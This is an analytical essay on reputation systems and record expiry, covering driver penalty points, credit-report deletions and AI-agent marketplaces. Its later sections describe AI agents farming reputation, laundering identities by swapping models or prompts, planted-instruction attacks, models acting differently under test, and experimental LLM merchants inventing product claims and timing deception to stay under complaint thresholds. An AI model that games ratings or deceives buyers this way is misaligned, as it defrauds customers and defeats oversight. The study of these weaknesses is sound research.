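The proof also assumes that accounts are free and that the system's only information about them is a single snapshot of who trusts whom. It therefore doesn't cover markets that charge for each account or gain further information by verifying purchases.

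A method can also avoid the problem by giving up symmetry and measuring trust from a fixed starting point, such as the user who is asking or a few accounts known to be honest. One such method, max-flow, treats each link as a pipe whose width is the amount of trust, and a party's score is the most water that could flow to it from the starting point. An offender's fake accounts may be joined by very wide pipes, but all the water reaching them must come through the few pipes from honest users to the offender.

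Under max-flow, fake accounts can't raise the attacker's score, but the attacker may still move up the ranking by lowering other parties' scores. Loiseau lists another method, PathRank, which prevents both. It ranks parties by the shortest chain of trust that leads to them from the starting point. All these methods impose a newcomer penalty of their own, because an honest newcomer whom nobody near the starting point knows gets a score close to zero.

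Other researchers have tried only to limit the damage. Christiano (2016), in *Provably manipulation-resistant reputation systems*, designed a system with a guaranteed limit on how much harm each malicious user can do. This limit is useful in practice only if malicious users can't easily create many identities.

### The harshest penalty an offender will accept

A seller that has cheated compares the penalty under its old name with the cost of starting again. Take a market with a trust threshold of 0.85, where sellers below the threshold have to cut their price by $20 to find a buyer. Opening a new account costs $30. A newcomer needs five good sales to reach the threshold, so changing names costs

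$$5 \times \$20 + \$30 = \$130$$

The seller has 16 good records and 2 bad ones, which gives it a score of 17/20, or 0.85. One fraud lowers the score to 17/21, and the seller needs six good sales to get back above 0.85. At $20 each, these cost $120, which is less than the $130 cost of switching to a new name, so the seller keeps its old one. It would switch if recovery took seven sales, because those would cost $140.

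Suppose a fraud brings in $150. Under the existing rule, the seller makes a profit of $30 on the fraud, stays in the market and repeats it. If the designer instead counted each fraud as two bad records, recovery would take 12 sales and cost $240. That would deter a seller who had to keep the same identity, but this seller can pay $130 for a new start and still make $20. The stricter rule reduces its profit by only $10, and buyers can no longer see its earlier frauds.

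Leniency lets the offender stay and repeat the offence, and strictness sends it back under another name. The penalty that counts is always the smaller of the two:

$$\text{effective penalty} = \min\left(\text{penalty under the old name},\ \text{cost of starting again}\right)$$

An honest seller faces the same choice after an accident. If a lost parcel counts as two bad records, the seller also saves $110 by opening a new account. Changing names is therefore weak evidence of fraud, especially in a market with strict rules.

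The example assumes that all sellers above the threshold do equally well. If buyers pay extra for a long record, an established seller loses more by leaving and will accept a harsher penalty. A seller with only a few sales has little to lose, so the limit for new accounts stays close to $130.

To deter larger frauds, the designer has to make starting again more expensive and raise the penalty under the old name to match. For a $500 fraud, it could require newcomers to complete 24 discounted sales, which brings the cost of a new start to $510. Every honest newcomer then pays $380 more than before. If one newcomer in a hundred would otherwise commit the fraud, the other 99 together pay about $37,600 extra to deter that one. Buyers receive this money as lower prices, but some honest sellers will decide the market isn't worth joining.

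## What people did when bad records expired

Kerr and Cohen programmed their simulated sellers to cheat, so they knew why the sellers did it. Researchers who study real people see only what those people did. Someone who misbehaves soon after a bad record expires may have timed the misconduct by waiting for that date. But the person may instead have become less careful once the next offence carried a smaller penalty, or may have fallen behind on loans that lenders would have refused if they had still seen the record.

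### Drivers in Quebec

Penalty points are a good first case because other road users treat a driver the same way before and after the points lapse. In Quebec, each conviction for a traffic offence adds points to the driver's record, such as three for running a red light, and those points lapse two years later. A driver who accumulates 15 points (12 until 1990) loses their licence.

Pinquet, Dionne and colleagues (2011), in *Incentive Mechanisms for Safe Driving*, followed about 40,000 Quebec drivers from 1983 to 1996. In their model, a driver chooses how much effort to put into driving safely by minimising

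$$e + \lambda(e)\,\Delta u$$

Here *e* is the burden of the effort, *λ*(*e*) is the rate at which the driver picks up convictions given that effort, and Δ*u* is what the driver would lose from the next conviction. This loss grows as the driver gets closer to the limit, so each conviction makes a rational driver more careful. It shrinks again as the old points approach the end of their two years, so the driver gradually becomes less careful before the points lapse.

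The data confirmed the first half of this. Up to seven points, drivers with more points offended more often, because bad drivers collect points. Those with seven points had 2.65 times the offence rate of similar drivers with none. Above seven, the pattern reversed, and a driver who went from seven points to nine became about 19% less likely to offend. The threat of losing the licence probably reduced offending by more than this 19%, since the drivers with nine points were presumably worse drivers to begin with.

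Pinquet and colleagues found that offences became rarer, not more common, as time passed since the last change in a driver's points. This doesn't refute the model, because drivers who go a long time without a conviction tend to be the safe ones, which could easily hide a gradual loss of care among the others.

*Assessing the Impact of Deterrence on Road Safety* (Chandler, 2012) used the records of almost 3 million Quebec drivers, enough to study the few who were close to the point limit. Among drivers with the same number of points on the same date in 2010, Chandler compared those who had three points expire that month with those who had none expire. Of the drivers who started with 10 points, 12.2% of those with expiring points committed an offence in the following two months, against 8.1% of those without. For drivers who started with 14 points, the figures were 10.7% and 5.9%.

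One objection is that some people drive much more in certain months. Someone who takes a long road trip every July is more likely to have points from two Julys ago and to get a ticket this July. Chandler replies that such habits should matter at any number of points, but the lapse made a measurable difference only among drivers with nine or more, not among those with seven or eight.

Drivers whose points were about to lapse also offended more in the two months before the date, by a similar margin. Quebec adds points on the day of conviction, which usually comes about two months after the offence, even for drivers with almost no points. A ticket in the last few weeks would therefore normally reach the record after the old points had gone, which made even a driver with 14 points less likely to lose the licence over it. Drivers who understood this could start driving less carefully before their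 points lapsed, much as Pinquet and colleagues' model predicts.

The same result would appear if the two groups had always differed for reasons unrelated to expiry. Chandler argues that the groups were alike, since they had similar numbers of points two years earlier. A stronger test would compare them a year before the lapse, when neither group had any reason to relax.

If the effect is real, these drivers knew the rule well. The licensing agency writes to drivers when they reach seven points but doesn't tell them when points lapse, so they must have kept track themselves. They may not have planned any offences, though. They may just have driven less carefully once the penalty was smaller, because another ticket would no longer lose them their licence. Nothing in the data shows drivers delaying offences until a particular date.

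The delay before conviction looks more deliberate. In about 760,000 cases, Chandler found that conviction took three to four months longer when the driver would lose their licence because of the new points. Drivers could use this delay to let old points lapse before the new ones were added. But they also had more reason to contest the ticket, which takes time even if the driver is innocent. Chandler's analysis of the delays doesn't compare drivers whose old points would lapse within weeks with those who had a year to wait, which would help separate the two motives. Quebec could make the tactic useless by counting points from the date of the offence.

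Drivers seem to have missed a subtler opportunity. In December 1992, Quebec introduced an insurance surcharge that drivers paid every two years and that rose in steps with the points they had collected since the last payment. Just before payment was due, one more offence would add an average of about $48 for a driver with two points, but only about $3 for a driver with four, who was unlikely to reach the next step. A driver who knew the steps would have been more careful with two points than with four. Pinquet and colleagues found no significant sign of this, and suggest that drivers didn't know the details. Offences fell by about 15% overall after the change, but the study had no comparison group outside the scheme, so something else may have caused part of the fall.

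### eBay sellers after a first complaint

A driver near the limit has more to lose with each offence, but an eBay seller may have less to lose after the first bad rating. Cabral and Hortacsu, in *The Dynamics of Seller Reputation*, model a seller whose spotless record brings in extra business. In their model, the first negative rating removes much of that advantage, so the seller has less to protect, makes less effort and soon collects more negative ratings.

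Their data on eBay sellers fit this account. In the version published in 2010, a typical seller's weekly sales growth fell from 5% to −8% after the first negative rating, and further negative ratings arrived 25% faster than the first had. Buyers might have become readier to complain once someone else had done so. To check, the researchers had a student read pairs of first and second complaints without knowing which was which. The student judged the second one nastier in 51% of pairs, about what chance would produce. This makes it less likely that buyers had become harsher, but it doesn't rule out the possibility that a seller's supplier had started sending worse goods.

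Sellers with worse records were also more likely to leave, and in the 2010 version they received more negative ratings than usual just before leaving. This pattern could come from sellers who cheat a last group of buyers before disappearing, or from failing businesses that ship late for a month and then close. To distinguish the two, one would need to know whether the departing sellers took unusually large orders or left with the buyers' money.

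The clearest sign of strategy is at the start of a seller's career. Cabral and Hortacsu found evidence consistent with sellers "buying a reputation", which means collecting good ratings as a buyer before starting to sell. This costs little, because anyone can get good ratings by paying promptly for a few small items. Some of these sellers may have planned fraud, but an honest newcomer has the same reason to collect ratings first.

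### Bankruptcies that disappear after ten years

When a default drops off a credit report, lenders start treating the borrower differently, and this change may partly cause any later default. US law requires credit bureaus, the companies that compile these reports, to leave out bankruptcies after ten years and most other bad marks after seven. A lender can still keep records of defaults on its own loans for as long as it likes.

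Musto (2004), in *What Happens When Information Leaves a Market?*, used the records of 44,353 Americans whose credit reports showed a bankruptcy in July 1994 and 20,000 whose reports did not. All the bankruptcies were Chapter 7, which cancels most debts in return for any property above a legal minimum. The law fixes the date a bankruptcy leaves the report years in advance, so a sudden change on removal is unlikely to come from a change in the borrower's circumstances. Musto also compared people whose bankruptcies were removed with others whose bankruptcies were more recent and stayed on the report.

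Removing a bankruptcy from a credit report helped most when the rest of the report was good. Former bankrupts whose credit scores had been just below the median moved ahead of another 19% of the population. Those with the best scores gained about $1,800 in credit card limits within a year. Those with very low scores gained almost nothing, because lenders could still see many other reasons to refuse them.

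The improvement didn't last. By September 1997, people whose bankruptcy mark had been removed owed about $8,200 more than their debts and scores in 1994 would have predicted. They were more likely to be behind on payments, and their scores had fallen below the predicted level. Musto concludes that the missing information led lenders to extend too much credit.

This shows that lenders lost useful information, but it is weak evidence that borrowers had planned to exploit the loss. The borrowers accepted loans that lenders were eager to offer (American banks sent out about three billion preapproved offers a year), and some then couldn't keep up with the payments, which could have happened without any plan.

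### Bust-out fraud

A deliberate version would look more like a bust-out, in which a borrower builds up a credit limit by paying reliably, then borrows up to the limit and never repays. Suppose someone opens five credit cards with limits of $1,000 each, buys groceries with them and pays every bill in full. After two years, each bank has raised its limit to $8,000. The borrower then spends $40,000 in a week and disappears. Building the record cost almost nothing, because people who pay in full each month usually owe no interest. Each bank immediately sees its own card reach the limit but may not learn about the others until the credit bureau receives its next update.

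Bust-out losses are hard to total because a bank often can't tell whether a borrower planned to default or lost a job, and may count both as ordinary bad debts.

Musto describes a legal route to much the same result. Someone who expects to go bankrupt can charge credit cards to the limit, make a few minimum payments and then file. In the bankruptcies Musto studied, lenders typically recovered about one cent on the dollar. Under the law at the time, a person could do this again six years after the first discharge, well before the first bankruptcy left the credit report.

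On average, the people in Musto's data did not carry out bust-outs after their records cleared. By September 1997 their card limits were about $3,150 higher than predicted, but their card debts were only about $1,900 higher. Someone carrying out a bust-out would have used the whole limit. A few people could still have done so without it showing in the averages.

Musto also looked for strategic default more directly. Some states let bankrupts keep more of their property, which makes default more attractive. Two years after the bankruptcy was removed from their records, former bankrupts in those states were more likely to be behind on payments. But the test covered only 96 people whose records had been cleared in this way, and the estimate changed direction several times across the five dates Musto examined. It was statistically significant only at the last date.

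Musto points out that the prospect of a clean report could also tempt people to go bankrupt in the first place. The ten-year wait weakens that temptation. With a discount factor of 0.9 per year, the whole $8,200 of extra borrowing would be worth only about $2,900 at the time of filing, even to someone who never meant to repay it.

### Sweden shortens its memory

Swedish credit bureaus must delete defaults after three years. Until October 2003, the main bureau did this only once a year, in December, so a default stayed on file for about three and a half years on average. From then on, it deleted each default exactly three years after it occurred. In *Should Defaults Be Forgotten?*, Bos and Nakamura (2014) used this change to study the effect of keeping defaults on file for a few extra months. They studied a random sample of 15,683 people and a larger sample of 132,358 people who had used pawnbrokers.

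Many borrowers held back loan applications until their last default had disappeared from their records, and applications then nearly doubled. This timing was honest, because someone who expects to be refused today and accepted in March has good reason to wait.

Bos and Nakamura looked for misconduct by comparing people whose last default came between January and August 2000 with those whose last default came in the same months of 2001. The earlier group waited about three years and five months for a clean record, and the later group waited three years. In the pawnbroker sample, the later group was more likely to default again one to two years after removal. The random sample had only 263 people in the two groups, too few to confirm this result.

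Both groups now faced the same penalty for a new default under the three-year rule, so careful planners would not have behaved this way. Bos and Nakamura suggest that people judged the penalty by their own experience and paid little attention to the law. If so, a shorter punishment made them less careful, but they weren't calculating when to default.

Selection is another possible explanation. To get a clean record, a person had to avoid any new default while waiting. The group that waited longer had five more months in which unreliable borrowers could default and drop out of the comparison. Those who remained would be slightly more reliable even if they had learned nothing from the wait.

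Keeping records for less time didn't lead to more defaults overall. The share of people with a new default in any two-month period fell slightly, from about 2.7% to 2.3% in the random sample. Banks had become stricter after the government announced the change, which probably explains part of the fall. Credit scores stayed better for at least two years after removal, unlike in Musto's study. A Swedish default can be much less serious than a bankruptcy, which may account for the difference.

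### Who gains when old records go

In Sweden, an unpaid bill of about $13 can lead to a recorded default if the creditor gets a legal order. Common causes include parking tickets and overdrawn accounts, and some people forget to pay or lose a dispute. Yet almost everyone with a default on file had a worse credit score than almost everyone without one. For three years, a person who forgot a parking ticket could have trouble renting a flat or getting a phone contract.

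Many people whose records expired turned out to be good risks. An earlier version of the Swedish study, *Should Defaults Be Forgotten?* (2012), reported that fewer than 27% of people defaulted again within two years of removal, whether their records had been kept for the longer or the shorter period. For the rest, the old default had become misleading. Some may also have taken more care because they now had a good record to protect, a possibility central to economic models of optimal forgetting.

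Old records can make it harder to find work as well as to borrow. In *The Labor Market Effects of Credit Market Information*, Bos, Breza and Liberman studied Swedes who already had difficulty getting loans and jobs. They estimate that one more year with a bad record cut wages by $1,000, about four times as much as it cut borrowing. The result may not hold elsewhere, as *Bad Credit, No Problem?* found that removing a bankruptcy from an American's credit report increased borrowing but had no effect on employment or earnings. The paper suggests American employers have many other ways to screen applicants.

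Removing bad records can reduce other borrowers' access to credit. In 2017, US credit bureaus removed public records other than bankruptcies from credit reports. According to *The Equilibrium Effect of Information in Consumer Credit Markets*, people who lost such a record got 6% higher credit card limits and ran up about 6% more card debt. Among people who had never had one, credit shifted away from groups in which these records had been common. Lenders could no longer tell who in those groups had a clean past, so they became warier of everyone in them.

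The largest example is from Chile, where a law made credit bureaus stop reporting the defaults of 2.8 million people, about a fifth of all adults, in February 2012. It covered anyone whose defaults totalled less than about $5,000 at the end of 2011. Banks could still see missed payments on bank loans through their regulator, but they could no longer see missed payments on debts to department stores and other creditors.

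In *The Equilibrium Effects of Information Deletion*, Liberman, Neilson and colleagues (2019) studied who gained and who lost. They used a computer model to predict each borrower's risk of default with and without the deleted records. Deletion lowered the predicted risk for people who had defaulted at a department store but otherwise looked reliable, and raised it for people with the same income and borrowing history who had never defaulted, because banks could no longer tell the two groups apart. They then compared changes in these groups' borrowing with changes among people whose predicted risk had barely moved.

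| Predicted risk after deletion | Share of borrowers | Change in new borrowing |
|---|---|---|
| At least 15% lower | 16% | up 11.8% |
| At least 15% higher | 53% | down 6.4% |

Total borrowing by these two groups fell by 3.5%, or about $40 million over six months. The median interest rate on small loans rose by about 5 percentage points, from 26%, while the rate on large loans didn't change. The people who lost most tended to be poor and have small loans. Apart from having paid their bills, they closely resembled the people the law was meant to help.

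Three years later, the number of people with reported defaults had almost returned to its old level. It was bound to rise, because the law had cleared millions of records at once and new defaults were still recorded as usual. Many people whose records were cleared defaulted again, but people with financial problems often do, and the figures don't show that they had waited for a clean record first.

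Borrowers could do little to plan around the Chilean law, because it erased only defaults that bureaus had reported before it passed. But Chile had passed a similar law in 2002, and a borrower who had seen two such deletions in ten years might reasonably expect a third.

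## What changes when the rated party is an AI agent

Quebec's drivers seem to have known when their penalty points would lapse, but they overlooked the steps in the insurance surcharge. A capable AI agent with the same incentives would probably have noticed both. It might work out a recovery rule by varying its conduct and watching its score. It might also build a record in hours instead of months, run many identities at once, and follow a plan without getting bored or careless.

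The evidence for these four abilities is uneven. At least one AI agent has built up a record within two weeks, and operators already run rating accounts in bulk, though simple scripts can do that too. Claims about the other two abilities, inferring a rule by probing it and cheating on schedule without lapses, are still guesses based on what AI models can do elsewhere.

### A record built in two weeks

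The GitHub account Kai Gritun appeared on 1 February 2026 and within two weeks had opened 103 pull requests (proposed code changes) across 95 repositories. *AI Agent Lands PRs in Major OSS Projects*, Gooding's report for the security company Socket, identified the account as an autonomous AI agent. Its profile didn't mention this. According to a report on longform.social, a developer named Lawson learned this only because the agent sent an email looking for work, offering to "start small to prove quality".

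Maintainers accepted 23 changes from the Kai Gritun account in 22 projects, including the development tool Nx. Under a Beta score, 23 good records and no bad ones give 0.96, enough to pass a trust threshold of 0.95. Jia Tan took eight months to become "practically a co-maintainer" of XZ Utils. But Kai Gritun had only about one accepted change per project, and it got work accepted only two or three times as fast as Jia Tan. The larger difference is that one operator could run a hundred such accounts at the same time.

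TechNadu's *AI Agent Targets OSS Maintainers with Autonomous Pull Requests, Bypassing Human Detection* (2026) uses the term "reputation farming" for how an AI agent built a record of accepted changes to open-source projects. The agent used that record to advertise for paid work, as honest freelancers also do, but an agent planning to misbehave later would have built the same record.

*Dissociative Identity* (Hu, Rong and Van Kleek, 2026) describes a faster version called speed washing. An agent automatically does many small jobs, builds a record within hours, and then exploits it on one valuable job. The paper predicts this but cites no case of it. The timing is plausible, since an agent doing one job per minute would need 18 minutes to collect the 18 good records required for a score of 0.95.

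Chishti and Oyinloye propose to keep a separate record for each kind of work and to give more weight to jobs that someone checked thoroughly. In their example, an agent with 500 debugging jobs gets no credit for them when it applies to audit a financial program that handles $10 million. A newer agent with 30 expert-reviewed audits is the stronger candidate. Nobody has tested the design, but it would slow speed washing, because expert reviewers can't check one job per minute.

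### Ratings for a fraction of a cent

ERC-8004 is a standard for public registries of AI agents. Registries using it opened on the Ethereum blockchain in January 2026, and on BNB Smart Chain and Base a few days later. For *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) collected every entry on all three up to 13 May 2026 and found about 173,000 registered agents and 155,000 ratings.

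Each agent gets a numbered token as its identity. The owner can attach a link to a file that describes what the agent does and where to reach it, and can change that link later. The owner can also sell the token. Ratings belong to the agent's number, so an operator could get a good record by buying another agent's token.

A rating consists of a number and two free-text labels. The standard sets no scale, so a 4 may mean four out of five or four out of a hundred, and some users have entered revenue in dollars. The registry can calculate an average, but whoever requests it must choose which raters and labels to include. Ratings don't lose weight as they age. A third registry, for independent checks of an agent's work, was not yet in use on any of the three blockchains. *A dataset of early blockchain-registered AI agents on Ethereum* (2026) omits it for lack of meaningful data.

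The main safeguard is that owners aren't allowed to rate their own agents, but they can get around it by opening another wallet, the blockchain equivalent of an account. Raters don't have to show that they dealt with the agent, and at least 98.7% of the ratings on each blockchain came with no proof of payment or of a completed task.

Suppose a buyer averages all of an agent's ratings and ignores anything outside the range from 0 to 100. To lift an agent with *n* ratings from an average of *m* to a threshold *T*, its owner needs this many perfect ratings:

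$$k = \frac{n\,(T - m)}{100 - T}$$

An agent with 20 ratings that average 60 needs 60 more ratings of 100 to raise its average to 90. On Base, where a rating costs about $0.0027, those would cost about 16 cents. If the range of ratings isn't limited, one large enough rating has the same effect. The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings with an average of 99.9, and a single rating of about −155,000 would bring that average down to zero for the same price as a positive rating.

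Xiong and colleagues looked for coordinated raters by tracing where each rater's wallet got its first money. They flagged groups of wallets that led back to the same source and removed all the ratings from those groups.

| Blockchain | Rated agents | Raters flagged | Rated agents left with no ratings | Median cost of a rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethereum | 1,559 | 73.5% | 15.8% | $0.055 |
| BNB Smart Chain | 4,310 | 59.2% | 77.9% | $0.0042 |
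| Base | 28,592 | 90.6% | 86.8% | $0.0027 |

A common source of money doesn't prove fraud, since a company could fund many wallets that rate agents honestly. Among agents that also had other ratings, the flagged ratings had typically raised the score by 11 points on Ethereum, lowered it by 9 on BNB Smart Chain and hardly changed it on Base. Some of the flagged ratings probably came from automated services that rate every agent they find.

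Few people had much reason to rely on these scores. Only 3% to 15% of registered agents, depending on the blockchain, had a valid description file that listed at least one service. On Base, the median agent whose income Xiong and colleagues could trace had received $0.70, which was still 259 times the cost of a rating.

The data show that one operator can run many identities at almost no cost, though this takes no intelligence. They provide little evidence of how agents exploit recovery rules, because an agent with a bad score in this setting doesn't need to rebuild it or wait for it to recover.

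### The same name with a different agent behind it

Even an honest rating describes the agent that did the job, and that agent may no longer exist. Hu and colleagues point out that a language-model agent consists of a model, a prompt containing its standing instructions, a set of tools and a memory. Its operator can replace any of these without changing the agent's name or rating. They compare this to giving a credit score to someone with dissociative identity disorder, in which a person has two or more distinct personality states and gaps in memory between them.

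They describe three kinds of laundering that follow from this. In config-swap laundering, the operator keeps the agent's name but changes what runs behind it. An agent with 198 good records and 2 bad ones has a Beta score of 0.985. If its operator switches to a cheaper model that fails three jobs in ten, the agent can do about 86 more jobs, and fail about 26 customers, before its score falls below 0.9. The operator may not intend any harm, because model suppliers often update their models without notice.

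A dishonest operator could alternate between two models, running a careful one until the agent's score recovers and a cheap one until it falls. The operator could then repeatedly build up a good reputation and exploit it without either model having to plan the cycle.

Clean-slate laundering is whitewashing, or shedding a bad reputation by returning under a new name, except that the operator can start an identical agent within seconds. Hu and colleagues conclude that a market where new names are free must either punish all newcomers, which they say would destroy it, or let cheats return without penalty. That overstates what Friedman and Resnick proved. In their game, mistreating newcomers reduced the average payoff only slightly unless turnover was high.

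In fork laundering, someone copies a trusted agent, alters the copy, and relies on its resemblance to the original. Researchers have reproduced models just by sending them questions and recording the answers. But a rating attached to a name doesn't transfer to the copy. The copy starts with a newcomer's score, so the trick works mainly on customers who ignore ratings and judge an agent by trying it out.

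Outsiders can change an agent too, by planting instructions or false memories in the text it reads. Hu and colleagues cite one such attack that succeeded 98% of the time. These attacks raise the honest error rate, because a well-meaning operator's agent can cheat customers on an outsider's instructions. Models may also behave differently when a situation looks like a test, so good test results are weak evidence of how an agent will treat customers.

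Hu and colleagues would tie an agent's name to its parts cryptographically, so that any change triggers a new evaluation and resets the reputation. They acknowledge that it is hard to decide how small a change should count. An agent's memory changes with every conversation, so a strict rule would reset its record constantly. A full reset would also let an operator escape a bad score by changing one word of the prompt and returning as a newcomer. To prevent this, the reset would have to remove good records and keep bad ones.

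### Punishing something that forgets

Hu and colleagues also argue that punishment can't rehabilitate an agent of this kind. A trader who loses customers after a fraud remembers the loss and may behave better. A language model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds, normally stay fixed while it is in use. After a penalty, the agent may write an apology and promise to improve, but it retains nothing from the penalty once its working text is cleared. An operator can give it a lasting memory, but can also edit or delete that memory.

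One paper argues that none of the four justifications for punishment set out by the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart applies to AI agents. Future penalties don't deter an agent that carries no expectations from one session to the next. Retribution makes no sense if the agent can't suffer. Removing an offender achieves little when its operator can start another copy. If the agent improves, it is because engineers retrained it, not because it learned from the punishment.

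Buyers need a dishonest agent either to behave or to lose its customers. A reputation system doesn't have to make the agent suffer or improve its character, so the objections that matter are those about deterrence and replacement.

The usual reply is that a penalty can deter the operator, who collects the agent's income and so has the same reason as any other seller to avoid bad ratings. After a bad rating, the operator can rewrite the prompt, buy a better model or retire the agent. Operators can swap parts to launder a rating, but swapping parts also lets an honest operator repair the agent.

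Hu and colleagues accept this for services whose operator customers can identify. They expect it to work less well as agents hire other agents, because the person at the end of a long chain takes the blame for decisions they could not control. It fails completely when no such person exists, for instance if an abandoned agent keeps running or an agent earns enough to pay for its own computing. They discuss one legal remedy that Arbel, Goldstein and Salib proposed, an "algorithmic corporation" that people own and AI systems run. The corporation could hold property, so it would have something to lose.

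At present, easily replaced names are a bigger obstacle to deterrence than agents without operators. The penalty deters the operator only if the bad record follows the operator to the next agent. On Ethereum, 1% of wallets own 58.5% of the agents in the registry, so a record for each owner would cover many agents. But some large owners are platforms that register agents for other people, and a dishonest owner can open more wallets.

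Another reply is that a penalty can deter the agent itself if it plans for future reward. The formulas for deterrence require only that the agent weigh present gains against later losses, so it need not suffer or have its weights changed. A model with fixed weights can do this if its prompt tells it to maximise profit over many rounds and its notes record what happened in earlier ones. However, an agent that can weigh the later losses from a lower score can also work out how soon the score will recover, and use that to game the recovery rule.

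### Experiments with language models

Language models respond to reputation in some settings. *Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs* (2025) tested a system called RepuNet on groups of 20 agents. In one scenario, run with three models, the cooperation rate was between 0.93 and 0.95 with RepuNet and between 0.09 and 0.25 without it. Hu and colleagues reply that RepuNet's agents kept the same names and parts throughout and that nobody tried to manipulate the system. Those conditions limit how far the result applies, but it still shows that fixed weights alone don't make reputation useless.

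Most tests of defences have used attackers that do not try to time their misbehaviour. *To trust or not to trust* (2025) describes a rule for teams of language models that removes an agent if a detector flags more than 80% of its messages over the last 20 queries. The rule caught every attacker and removed no honest agent. But an agent that knew the rule and sent one message per query could send 16 bad messages out of every 20 without being removed. A separate filter that screens individual messages would still limit the damage.

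No published experiment seems to show an agent discovering a recovery rule by itself and then exploiting it, though two come close.

#### Sellers who reset their names

In *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets*, Lei, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) built a market with ten sellers and ten buyers, all run by OpenAI's GPT-4o. Over ten rounds, sellers chose whether to make good or poor products and how to describe them. An honest sale of a good product earned $4, and passing off a poor product as a good one earned $6. Buyers rated each purchase, but their ratings appeared after a delay. From a certain round onward, sellers could reset their reputations.

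In every round, Lei and colleagues asked each seller whether it would exploit various weaknesses, most of them from Kerr and Cohen's list. The sellers always said they would cheat in a final round, chose to reset a bad reputation 63% of the time, and said they would exploit delayed ratings 16% of the time. They actually reset their reputations about 11 times per run, roughly once per seller. The researchers conclude that the agents exploit reputation systems without being told to.

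The evidence for this is weaker than it looks. The list of permitted actions included the reset and described it as a way to refresh the seller's reputation, so the agents didn't have to discover that use themselves. The interview questions were also leading. One told all sellers, whether or not it was true, that they had collected many bad reviews through fraud, and asked if they would like to clear those reviews. Another was meant to detect sellers who build a reputation to exploit it, but asked about lowering prices, which sellers in this market couldn't do.

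Sellers also gained nothing from the resets. Buyers had more than enough money to buy all the goods, so every product sold, whatever the seller's rating. A profit-maximising seller would have ignored its reputation and misdescribed everything, earning $54 a round instead of the $16 it could make from honest sales of good products. The GPT-4o sellers misdescribed only about a quarter of the units they listed.

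When Lei and colleagues let sellers back a listing with a deposit that they would forfeit for a false claim, the number of misdescribed products fell from 46 to 14 per run. A calculating seller would have skipped the deposit and kept cheating, since its goods would still have sold. The agents seem to have responded more to how the rules described cheating than to how much they could earn from it.

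#### Merchants who cheat again when their rating recovers

The experiments in *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* gave reputation more weight, because a lower rating meant fewer sales. Four different models acted as merchants and wrote product descriptions over six rounds. They were free to invent features, and did so often even when told to be honest. The platform couldn't check the claims and saw only complaints. It updated each merchant's rating, *r*, on a scale from 0 to 1:

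$$r_{\text{next}} = r + \rho\,(1 - r) - \text{penalty}$$

The recovery rate, *ρ*, is the share of the gap between *r* and 1 that closes in each round. With a *ρ* of 0.2, a rating of 0.5 rises to 0.6, 0.68 and 0.74 over three rounds without a penalty. Yu and Singh's score rises the same way after good acts, but here the rating rises as long as the merchant avoids too many complaints.

The rating penalty alone hardly changed the merchants' behaviour. They didn't work out from their falling ratings that invented features reduced their sales, though six rounds gave them little time to learn. They invented far fewer features once the researchers reminded them, after each drop in rating, to watch their rating and sales and to reconsider whatever might have reduced them. The reminder was short and didn't mention honesty. An unrelated reminder at the same moments had no effect.

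The improvement lasted only while the rating was falling, because the reminder appeared only after a drop. Once the rating recovered, the reminder disappeared and the merchants began inventing features again. From outside, this looks like a build-and-cheat cycle, though its cause was much simpler.

When the lesson stayed in the merchants' memory for the rest of the run, the share of added claims that were false settled at much lower levels, 16% and 20%, for the two models that had invented the most. Their behaviour changed even though their weights did not, which counts against the view that penalties can't influence such agents. The result also supports part of Hu and colleagues' argument, because the lesson was a note that an operator could delete.

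The researchers also tested deliberate gaming. Their platform forgave a certain rate of complaints, to protect honest sellers from mistaken ones, and they told merchants to stay just within that allowance. Suppose that 5% of satisfied buyers complain by mistake, 60% of misled buyers complain, and the platform forgives a complaint rate of up to 7.5%. If a share *f* of the merchant's claims is false and misleads the same share of buyers, the merchant stays within the allowance when

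$$0.60\,f + 0.05\,(1 - f) \leq 0.075$$

which gives an *f* of at most about 4.5%. A merchant at this level cheats a few buyers in every round and, apart from chance variation, never pays a penalty.

The models missed their target by a wide margin. Between 47% and 77% of their added claims were false, and their ratings collapsed. They misled 24% to 35% of buyers, compared with 2.3% for a merchant that used the allowance perfectly. All four models date from 2024 or 2025, and newer ones may calibrate better. A better-calibrated merchant would mislead far fewer buyers in each round, but it would keep its high rating and could continue indefinitely.

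## How much forgiveness the theory recommends

The designer of a recovery rule has to decide how long a bad record should count, whether agents game the rule on purpose or drift into it. Economic theory gives a minimum, which depends on how much a party can gain by cheating, and several reasons not to go far beyond it.

### The shortest exclusion that deters

Suppose a party earns an honest profit of *v* in each period. By cheating once it gains an extra *g*, and then nobody deals with it for *T* periods, after which it returns with full trust. With a discount factor of *d*, the profit it loses is worth *v*(*d* + *d*<sup>2</sup> + … + *d*<sup>*T*</sup>) at the time of the fraud. Cheating doesn't pay if

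$$g \;\leq\; v\,\frac{d\,(1-d^{\,T})}{1-d}$$

At a discount factor of 0.95, the right-hand side is 19*v* × (1 − 0.95<sup>*T*</sup>). If a party gains 5*v* by cheating, five periods of exclusion are too few to deter it, because it loses only 4.30*v*. Six periods are just enough, because it loses 5.03*v*. Permanent exclusion takes away 19*v*, so no length of exclusion deters a party that can gain more than that.

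Honest parties are also excluded under these rules. If an honest party gets a bad record by accident in 1% of the periods in which it trades, it trades for 100 periods on average and then sits out six. It therefore spends 6/106 of its time, or about 5.7%, shut out of the market.

| Gain from cheating | Shortest exclusion that deters | Time an honest party spends shut out |
|---|---|---|
| 1*v* | 2 periods | 2.0% |
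| 5*v* | 6 periods | 5.7% |
| 10*v* | 15 periods | 13.0% |
| 15*v* | 31 periods | 23.7% |
| 18*v* | 58 periods | 36.7% |
| more than 19*v* | none | |

Accidents also weaken the threat itself. A party that may lose its good standing through bad luck has less reason to protect it. If *ε* is the honest error rate, the condition becomes

$$g \;\leq\; v\,\frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,(d-d^{\,T+1})}{1-(1-\varepsilon)\,d-\varepsilon\,d^{\,T+1}}$$

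With a 1% error rate, six periods of exclusion deter only gains up to 4.74*v*, so deterring a gain of 5*v* requires seven. The largest gain that permanent exclusion can deter falls from 19*v* to 15.8*v*.

These figures generously assume that everyone learns of a fraud before the next period and refuses to deal with the cheat until the exclusion ends. They assume that the cheat earns nothing elsewhere, can't take a new name, and doesn't know when it will leave the market. If only half of all frauds are detected, a fraud worth 5*v* needs a 15-period exclusion, the same as a fraud worth 10*v* when every fraud is detected. The figures also treat the gain from fraud as the same in every period, whereas a real agent can wait for a rare deal worth 25*v*.

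### When a longer record helps

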